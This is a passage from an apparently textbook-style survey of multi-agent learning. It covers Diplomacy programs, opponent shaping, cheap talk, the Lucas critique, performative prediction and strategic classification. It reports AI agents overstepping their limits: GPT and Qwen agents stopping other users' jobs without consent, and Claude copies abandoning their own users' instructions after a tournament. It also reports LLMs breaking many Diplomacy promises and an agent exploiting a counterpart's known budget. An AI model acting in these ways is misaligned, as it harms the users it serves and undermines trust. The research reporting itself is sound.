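| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
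|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised program | DORA | 3.2% |

This is close to a controlled comparison, because the map, the rules for moving and winning, and the basic learning method stayed the same, though the opponents changed from top humans to programs. Failure to learn the larger game well doesn't alone explain DORA's results, because two separately trained copies should then have been about equally weak and scored near 14.3% against each other. Instead, each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. The researchers conclude that separate runs probably reached different equilibria. Two players who can both gain by attacking a third still have to agree on who attacks and who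 supports, and a newcomer who expects a different arrangement will fail to coordinate with them.

### Learning a group's conventions from a few observations

An agent may need surprisingly little data to find out which equilibrium a group plays. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play but also rewarded them for matching a few observed actions of the group they would later join. Each agent maximises

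expected reward + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and an action a, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action, and λ sets how much the observations count.

In a traffic game with ten agents, ordinary self-play led some groups to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a new agent to the convention of the group it joined. Imitation alone failed with so little data. The new agent could learn how to drive from the game's rewards, so it needed the observations only to learn which side to drive on.

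In a communication game, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, so at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages were possible. The speaker could learn the right language by imitation, but the listener also needed self-play.

The third game was a Stag Hunt, in which two agents can collect plants worth 1 each or catch a stag together for 5 each. Ordinary self-play never produced joint hunting, because an agent gets nothing for hunting while its partner is still collecting plants. Agents given a moderate number of observations of a partner who hunts often learned to hunt too.

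Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes that the group already follows a stable convention and that its members have no incentive to stop cooperating. They left partly conflicting interests to future work. In Diplomacy, a player has to know what others usually do and when they will depart from it for their own benefit.

### Planning that stays close to human play

A program can imitate people, but imitation tends to produce weaker play than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed this with a method called piKL, which plans ahead but pays a penalty for departing from human play. Each player i is assumed to maximise

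uᵢ(π) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected payoff, πᵢ its policy and τᵢ a policy learned by imitating people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as πᵢ favours actions that people rarely choose. If action a has an expected payoff of Q(a) given what the others do, the best policy chooses it with a probability proportional to

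τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, although B would raise the expected score by 0.1. The modelled player chooses B about 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. Lowering λ therefore makes the player depart from habit for smaller gains.

Planning can make a model more human-like as well as stronger. When Jacob and colleagues added search to a network that imitated chess players rated around 1900, its accuracy at predicting such players' moves rose from 53.2% to as much as 54.3%. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human actions as well as imitation did, and it played much better.

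#### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with DORA's training method to build Diplodocus. It chooses its moves as follows:

1. A network trained on human games supplies τ, the human-like policy, for every player.
2. Another network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
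3. The program simulates the turn many times. In each simulation, every player draws a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 at random and chooses an action with the piKL formula, using the average payoffs from earlier simulations.
4. Diplodocus plays its own action with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to maximise its score. On the first turn it uses higher values, so that its openings look more human.

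During training, Diplodocus plays against itself with a similar procedure and learns to evaluate positions assuming that play will continue in a strong but human-like way. The human-like policy stays fixed, which keeps the program from developing its own conventions. Diplodocus thus models the other players as a mixture of habitual and calculating players.

The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The people received an hourly wage regardless of their results, to discourage collusion. The ranking covers the 43 players, including the programs, who played at least five games.

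| Participant | Average score | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot, a best response to imitation | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ in training. The margins are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. The evidence that Diplodocus-High is better than DORA is much stronger, because the 14-point gap between them is almost three standard errors. In a larger test against other programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA.

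BRBot's lower score in that test shows a limit of modelling others by imitation alone. The imitating network makes serious mistakes that people rarely make, and a policy trained as a best response to it comes to rely on those mistakes. Diplodocus models the other players as avoiding the most damaging ones. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

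### Diplomacy with negotiation

In the full game, players exchange private messages before they move, and their promises are not binding. Meta's 2022 program Cicero combined a language model with a planner based on piKL. It first chose its intended moves and then wrote messages that fitted them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

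Good negotiation seems to explain little of this success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only three of the copies able to send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games may understate the value of talking, since copies of one program already share conventions. But the researchers also ran two dozen games with people, and Cicero won nearly every time while being less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a program.

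General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best, though newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Illegal orders were still common, at 6% to 14%.

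In a separate analysis of four models, the share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A partner should therefore rely more on promises that are easy to keep. Failing to act also counted as a breach, so these figures don't measure deceit directly. A language model judged the promises, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

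Friendly relations may also make a player do worse. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2, but with messages the gap was only 0.65 points and not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi K2 was aggressive against weak opponents and much more restrained against strong ones, so how it treated one kind would be a poor guide to how it would treat the other.

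### Shaping what the other agent learns

Diplodocus and Cicero predict what others will do, but an agent can also try to influence what others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learning agent adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

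V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step, and η is the size of that step. Since the step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can differentiate through it to calculate how a change in its own policy would alter what the other agent learns.

The café and the baker provide a simple example. If the café pays promptly with probability p and the baker delivers fresh bread with probability q, their expected payoffs are

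- café: 2 + 2q − p
- baker: 1 + p − q + 2pq

An ordinary learner in the café's position sees that its payoff falls by 1 for each unit of p, so it learns to pay late. The baker's payoff changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1, so the baker's next step changes q by η(2p − 1). After that step, the café's payoff is

2 + 2q + 2η(2p − 1) − p

This changes with p at a rate of 4η − 1. A LOLA café therefore learns to pay promptly more often if η is above 1/4, because the baker then learns fast enough to make prompt payment worthwhile.

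In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners almost always ended up defecting, and their payoffs averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than a pair of ordinary learners, but the LOLA agent gained more.

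#### Where LOLA fails

LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs, its parameters and how it learns. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from behaviour. In their game, two agents collect coins, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. Agents with access to the true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for agents that estimated them.

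Another weakness of LOLA is that it looks only one step ahead. If η is 0.2, a LOLA café will learn to pay late, because the rate, 4η − 1, is negative. Looking two steps ahead would change the rate to 8η − 1, which is positive, so the café would learn to pay promptly.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. This behaviour can push the agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would have preserved.

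#### Inferring the other agent from its behaviour

Later methods avoid some of these assumptions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes model-free opponent shaping, in which an outer agent observes how an inner agent's play affects the opponent over many learning steps. The outer agent can then optimise for long-term effects without a formula for how the opponent learns.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, go further and do without a separate outer agent. They trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half the games, a network faced another learning network, and in the other half a random fixed policy. The network wasn't told which type of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the moves so far and adapt during the game.

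To find out why the networks learned to cooperate, the researchers first trained a network only against fixed policies, and it quickly adapted to each one. They then trained a second network against this adaptable one, and the second learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

The networks learned to defect when the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the fixed policies from training. Knowing more about the other player led to a worse outcome for both, because the networks no longer had to learn to adapt during a game. The experiments used small networks in a single game, so it is unclear whether the same training would produce cooperation in more complex settings.

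### Teams against teams

If the members of each team share everything they know, a zero-sum contest between two teams is like a game between two players, and the minimax theorem applies. Bakhtin and colleagues say this is why self-play worked in the video game Dota 2.

If team-mates can't share information, the minimax guarantee can be much lower. Suppose two team-mates each choose heads or tails, and their opponent guesses at the same time. The team wins if the team-mates match each other and the opponent guesses wrong. If both team-mates see a coin toss hidden from their opponent and follow it, they always match and win half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they match only half the time and win a quarter of the games, and no other pair of independent policies guarantees more. The team-mates therefore need a convention that they both know and their opponent doesn't.

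### Separate agents for separate users

People increasingly use AI agents that have to share a budget, a calendar or a codebase with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals, but useful compromises were possible. The table shows results for teams whose agents could send each other messages.

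| Shared resource | Measure | Claude Opus 5: team / coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of best possible value | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

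The reasons for failure varied. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did act fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often committed before receiving it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46% for trying again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

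Conflicting interests contributed less to these failures than the setting might suggest. The coordinator also saw every user's request, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of different goals from that of scattered information. A team lead with no jobs of its own improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order helped no more than trying again.

GPT and Qwen models stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good result for the group can hide poor treatment of individual users.

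Even a correct forecast of how often others will choose a resource may not be enough to share it well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested shared resources to complete eight jobs. Agents running the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine saw the same arbitrary number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The most popular resource received almost the same share of requests overall, 160 of 216 in the first case and 158 of 216 in the second, but these requests were spread differently across groups because agents with identical instructions tended to make the same choice.

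Agents can also settle a conflict in a way their users might not want. A post on the forum LessWrong, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, describes Anthropic research in which several copies of Claude Mythos 5 had conflicting instructions for one codebase. They eventually recognised that the others weren't hostile and held a tournament to see whose version performed best. The losers gave up control of the codebase and abandoned their own users' instructions.

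## What changes when others follow their own interest and adapt to the agent's policy?

Most people and firms an agent deals with are neither partners nor enemies. To predict how they will react to a new policy, the agent has to know what they want, what they can do and what they would give up by choosing each option.

### Opportunism

*Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Guile includes lying, cheating, staying silent about a defect, and keeping to the letter of a contract while violating its spirit. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, which counts the baker who responds to late payment by supplying ordinary bread as an opportunist, even though the baker hides nothing.

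Computer scientists have applied Williamson's definition of opportunism to groups of artificial agents. In *Towards a Framework for Detecting Opportunism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Luo, Meyer and Knobbout use their standard example of a seller who knows that a cup is broken and sells it to a buyer who doesn't. An adversary might do the same, but a refund guarantee would lead the opportunist to sell sound cups, while the adversary might still sell broken ones and accept the cost of the refund to inconvenience the buyer.

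Williamson believes that most people do business without cheating most of the time, but that contracts need safeguards because a determined minority would otherwise exploit the rest. Suppose a baker must spend 100 on special tins for one café and thinks there is a 20% chance that the café will cancel without paying. To break even, the baker must charge 125 for the tins, since 80% of 125 is 100. If the café pays in advance, the baker can charge 100, so the safeguard saves 25 for a café that never meant to cancel.

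The designer of a multi-agent system may not know what each agent values, and so can't tell which agents will be opportunists. Luo, Knobbout and Meyer (2018) propose giving potential victims the knowledge they lack, for instance by telling a buyer about the cup being sold. The designer then has to weigh this protection against the agents' privacy.

AI agents can exploit such knowledge too. In the bargaining experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier agent knew the purchaser's maximum budget and used it to anchor the negotiation.

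### How much can a biased adviser reveal?

Deception works less well on someone who expects it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs. The amount, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul). The customer wants to buy exactly m, while the mechanic wants the customer to buy m + b, where b is the mechanic's bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount bought and the amount it wants.

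If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would add b to each one. A customer who knew this would subtract b, and the mechanic would then add 2b. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, but rough ones can. Suppose the mechanic says only which of several intervals contains m, and the customer buys the amount at the middle of that interval. When m lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the mechanic must be indifferent between the two messages. The mechanic's preferred amount, the boundary plus b, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it.

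With N intervals, the shortest has length

(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N

This must be positive, so the maximum number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Intervals | Customer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0.083 |

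The intervals are shortest at the bottom because the mechanic is most credible when recommending little work. With a bias of 0.2, the customer can believe "it needs almost nothing", but can't tell how much work is needed when the mechanic recommends more. To interpret the messages, the customer has to know the mechanic's bias as well as what the mechanic usually says. The two also need a convention, because there are equilibria with fewer messages, including one in which the customer ignores the mechanic.

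This distrust hurts the mechanic too. With a bias of 0.2, the mechanic's average loss is 0.061 + 0.04 = 0.101, but it would be 0.04 if the mechanic could commit to honest reports. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same problem in the sale of a used car. The seller of a good car wants to reveal its condition and the buyer wants to know it, but the buyer has no reason to believe the seller.

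### The Lucas critique

An agent might ignore what others say and study what they do. In the 1970s, economists evaluated government policies with large statistical models of this kind. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), summarised the approach in one equation:

next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for the numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much they spend out of extra income. Economists estimated θ from past data, then used the equation to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that people choose how to behave based on the policy they expect, so θ changes when the policy changes. The estimates can be accurate for the old policy and still give wrong predictions for a new one.

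For example, suppose consumers spend in proportion to the income they expect in the long run. If their income has often risen and fallen temporarily, they will respond cautiously to a rise. An equation fitted to those years accurately describes this caution. If the government then announces a permanent yearly payment, consumers will immediately raise their spending by the full long-run amount. With a discount factor of 0.95 and typical year-to-year swings in income, the old equation might predict only a third of this increase in the first year and 84% in the fifth.

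Lucas also estimated the size of the error for a tax credit on investment. Earlier forecasts had treated such credits as permanent. A permanent credit makes equipment cheaper both this year and next, so firms have no reason to hurry. A temporary credit gives them a reason to buy now what they would otherwise have bought later. If q is the chance that the government introduces the credit next year when there is none now, and p is the chance that it keeps an existing one, the true effect of switching it on is larger than the forecast by a factor of

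(1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)) / (r + d)

where r is the cost of capital and d the rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas used 0.14 for r and 0.15 for d. A credit that is off for five years on average and on for one has q = 0.2 and p = 0, which gives a factor of about 4.5. For a credit that comes and goes every year, the factor is about 7. Lucas conceded that the figures would probably be smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

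The most famous example is about inflation. Sellers who see their own price rise can't tell at first whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more. The data then show a stable link between inflation and output. But if the government permanently raises inflation to exploit this link, sellers come to expect it and production returns to its old level.

Forecasters in Lucas's time already knew that their equations drifted, and they corrected them whenever recent errors ran in one direction. This produced good short-term forecasts, but Lucas pointed out that their accuracy was not evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that people's responses become predictable when they understand the rule the government follows, as the contractor understood the inspector's policy.

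### Predicting behaviour under new rules

One answer to Lucas's critique is to estimate something the new policy doesn't change, such as what people want, and then work out how they would pursue it under the new rules. Economists call this structural estimation.

In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each values the item at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, and the seller receives 1/3 on average. If the seller switches to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the other bidder's bid, an analyst who expects the same bids will predict an average revenue of 1/6. But bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid their full value. An analyst who doubles the old bids to recover the values will correctly predict 1/3.

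Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, list the assumptions behind this method:

- The bidders are in equilibrium both before and after the change.
- Only one set of values could have produced the observed bids.
- The new game has only one equilibrium.
- The analyst has described the bidders' payoffs correctly.

To test how much depends on these assumptions, Peysakhovich and colleagues let each player fall short of a best response by up to a small amount, ε, and calculated the best and worst outcomes consistent with the data. In the auction, an ε of 0.01 is only 4% of the winner's average gain. But a bidder who underbids by Δ loses just Δ²/2, so an ε of 0.01 allows errors of up to √0.02, or about 0.14. If everyone underbids by that much, the seller's expected revenue falls from 0.33 to about 0.19. Misjudging the bidders' values from the old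 auction can cause a similar error. The ranges between the best and worst outcomes were much wider than the ordinary statistical margins, so collecting more bids would not have helped much.

Sometimes the data can't reveal what people want, even if everyone is perfectly rational. In a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5, no bid can benefit people who value the item at less than 0.5, so their bids don't show what they would pay if the minimum were lower. Similarly, under one school choice system that Peysakhovich and colleagues studied, a student who lists a school first may like it best or may be avoiding the risk of ending up at a much worse school.

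In such cases, *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) also recommends predicting a set of outcomes instead of a single one. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) considers looking up how players behaved when the same conditions arose under the old policy. This avoids solving for an equilibrium, but it assumes that players will respond to those conditions the same way under the new policy, which Lucas doubted.

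Allowing for small mistakes doesn't solve every problem with the assumption of rationality. Peysakhovich and colleagues note that people's errors are often systematic and can leave them much worse off, in which case the true outcome may lie outside the calculated range.

### Retraining instead of modelling goals

An agent can also keep adjusting to what others do without modeling what they want. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this approach for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the data that result when the bank uses the model θ. The response function D describes how the data depend on the model, but not why people respond as they do.

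Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a smaller error when each is measured on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. In one version of their example, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. For a second coin, the same formulas apply to tails.

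| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. The stable model is exactly right about the chance of heads. The optimal model exaggerates that chance, which lowers its overall error by making the coin less random and so easier to predict. A forecaster that cares only about accuracy can therefore become more accurate by pushing people towards predictable behaviour.

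Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. According to a later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), it is guaranteed to converge if the data change little enough when the model changes, relative to how sharply the error curve bends around its minimum. If predictions strongly influence the data, there may be no stable model, or finding one may be computationally intractable, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

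Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining work even then. Suppose a video site promotes the videos that it expects people to watch, so that

watch time = quality + 2 × predicted watch time

For a video of quality 1, if the first prediction is 0, retraining produces predictions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, growing without limit. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is a fifth of the value that fits the data, so the predictions are 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching 1/3. The predictions for a video of quality 2 approach 2/3, so the site ranks the two videos correctly, although it underestimates how long people will watch.

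The site can work out its influence from two rounds of retraining. The prediction rises by 0.2 in the first round and 0.08 in the second, a ratio of 0.4, and multiplying this by 5 to undo the penalty gives the influence of 2. This only works if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds. Without the penalty, the stable prediction would be −1, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. Watch time can't be negative, so a prediction isn't useful just because it is consistent with the data it produces.

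*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people's responses are smooth instead of relying on knowledge of their goals. This assumption is more plausible for a large population than for one person. If a thousand contractors each switched sites abruptly but at different points, their average response could still be smooth.

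### Gaming and improvement

A bank also needs to know whether people who change in response to its rule become better borrowers. Researchers study this under the name strategic classification. The bank publishes a rule, applicants change their features at a cost, and the bank applies the rule to the changed features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

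f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score under the rule and c the cost of the change. If the changes raise the true outcome on average, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming.

Suppose loan applicants with steady work repay if they have at least 2 months of living expenses saved, and those without it repay if they have at least 4. The bank can't observe who has steady work, but in its records everyone with steady work belongs to a professional association and nobody else does. Savings are a causal feature because they help people repay, whereas membership is only correlated with repayment. Joining the association costs an applicant 1, each extra month of savings costs 1, and a loan is worth 2.5.

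The bank considers two rules. Under the combined rule, it adds 2 to members' savings and approves applicants whose total is at least 4. Under the savings rule, it approves applicants whose savings are at least 4, regardless of membership.

| Applicant | Savings | Steady work and membership | Under the combined rule | Under the savings rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | Yes | Gets the loan and repays | Gets the loan and repays |
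| Ben | 2 | Yes | Gets the loan and repays | Saves 2 more, gets the loan and repays |
| Cal | 2 | No | Joins, gets the loan and defaults | Saves 2 more, gets the loan and repays |
| Dee | 0 | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

On past data, the combined rule makes no mistakes, while the savings rule wrongly rejects Ben. Once applicants respond, the savings rule makes no mistakes, but the combined rule wrongly accepts Cal, who games it by joining because that is easier than saving. Under the savings rule, Cal saves and becomes able to repay, which raises the share of good borrowers from 50% to 75%.

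A rule that uses only a non-causal feature can also encourage improvement. Suppose the association were free to join but admitted new members only if they had four months' savings. A bank that looked only at membership would then make no mistakes, because Cal would have to save to join. Miller and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever changing the non-causal feature and a causal one together is easy enough. The bank therefore has to know how hard each change is to make, as well as which features cause repayment.

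### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to discover what causes what. Suppose two variables, such as open-source contributions and programming skill, are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. We could ask the method for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. The method will find one if contributions cause skill, and report failure if skill causes contributions. Repeating this test for each link gives the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram.

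Past observations alone generally aren't enough to find these directions, so the method must have used some other causal knowledge. The proof assumes that some change in a cause raises its effect on average, which holds in many standard models but not all. It doesn't show that good incentives are impossible to design, since the bank could run experiments. It also applies only to methods that work in general, so a particular bank might still choose a good rule by luck.

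In practice, it can be hard to say whether a feature is causal. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that people often change an observed feature by changing something the institution can't see. Cal could raise a savings balance by spending less or by borrowing from a cousin for a week. The bank would see the same balance either way, but only spending less would help with repayment.

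### When do causal features help both sides?

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that explains why the savings rule succeeds in the example. The result covers cases where a hidden factor, such as steady work, affects the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features. If everyone in that range can leave it with limited effort, some rule based only on causal features makes no mistakes once people have responded. That rule still makes no mistakes no matter how much more effort people become willing to make.

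In the example, steady work matters only to people with between two and four months' savings, so the savings rule makes no mistakes as long as a loan is worth more than 2. If a loan were worth 3.5, the combined rule would do worse than before, because Dee would join, save for two months and then default as well. But if a loan were worth only 0.5, nobody would respond and the combined rule would make no mistakes. The advantage of causal features depends on how strongly people respond.

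The hidden factor may instead matter at every level of savings. For this case, Góis and colleagues compare rules that a bank has fitted to old data. A rule that uses only causal features loses some information, but the loss is bounded. If the hidden factor has two possible values, for example, the loss is at most one bit per applicant. The loss from a rule that uses all the features is unbounded, because people can change the non-causal ones until they no longer predict anything. Góis and colleagues tested their results mainly on simulated data.

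The bank can gain at the applicants' expense. Under the combined rule, Ann and Ben each gain 2.5 and Cal gains 1.5, for a total of 6.5. Under the savings rule, Ann still gains 2.5, but Ben and Cal gain only 0.5 each, for a total of 3.5. Góis and colleagues prove that applicants as a group lose in the short term when the bank starts to anticipate their responses, provided the bank can choose from a wide enough range of rules.

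But defaulting also has a cost, which applicants in this model ignore when they decide how to respond. If it costs Cal more than 3, the group does better under the savings rule. In general, for the group to benefit, the cost of a wrong approval has to exceed the sum of the applicants' extra effort and the value of the loans they no longer get, divided by the number of people who avoid a wrong approval. Góis and colleagues give an example in which this threshold is lower than the value of the loan.

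A change that benefits the group overall can still leave some members worse off. Ben would have repaid under either rule, but has to save for two more months only because the bank can't tell Ben from Cal.

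## When does an agent need a causal model of the interaction?

The bank could not choose a good lending rule until it knew which features cause repayment. An agent that plans to change its own policy has a similar problem, because its policy may affect other agents' policies. Causal diagrams help show when it does, and when a record of the others' past behaviour is enough.

### Diagrams that contain decisions

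A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also show what happens when someone intervenes. The intervention do(X = x) forces X to take the value x. It removes the arrows into X and leaves the tables for all other quantities unchanged.

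Take the café whose summer visitors bring in money and also allow the baker to hire help. Suppose visitors come in half of all months. In those months the café pays promptly 90% of the time and the bread is fresh 80% of the time. In the other months the figures are 10% and 20%, and payment itself has no effect on the bread. Then

- P(fresh | prompt) = (0.5 · 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.74
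- P(fresh | do(prompt)) = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5

Someone who hears that the café has paid should expect fresh bread with probability 0.74, but the café should use 0.5 when it decides whether to pay.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to such a network. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. A decision has no table of probabilities until the agent chooses a policy. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each agent has its own squares and diamonds.

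### Two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses an example with two mice to show what a single-agent diagram leaves out. The mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and see what the other mouse does. In the cooperative version, both benefit if either finds the cheese. In the competitive version, they race for it. A single-agent diagram would treat the second mouse as part of the environment, like a draught that carries the smell.

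Rajcic and Søgaard draw the cooperative version so that a mouse's payoff does not depend on the other's decision. This can't be right in general, since a mouse that fails to find the cheese still benefits if the other succeeds. A smaller example shows what depends on the other mouse. Suppose there are two tunnels, the smell suggests a 0.8 probability that the cheese is on the left, and the mice choose at the same moment. In the cooperative version, both get 1 if either finds the cheese. In the race, only the mouse that gets the cheese receives 1, and if both pick the correct tunnel, each is equally likely to get it.

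| First mouse | Second mouse | Cooperative version: payoff to each | Race: payoff to the first mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0.2 |
| Right | Right | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In this example, the cooperating mice should split up, so each needs a model of the other to predict where it will go. The racing mouse should go left whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need a model of its rival.

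Both results depend on the payoffs. If the smell is fainter and the cheese is on the left with probability 0.6, a racing mouse whose rival goes left earns 0.3 on average by following and 0.4 by going right, so it needs to predict the rival. This need arises once the probability falls below two thirds. If the cooperating mice each get 1 for every mouse that reaches the cheese, each should go left whatever the other does, like the volunteers at the food bank.

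### Strategic relevance

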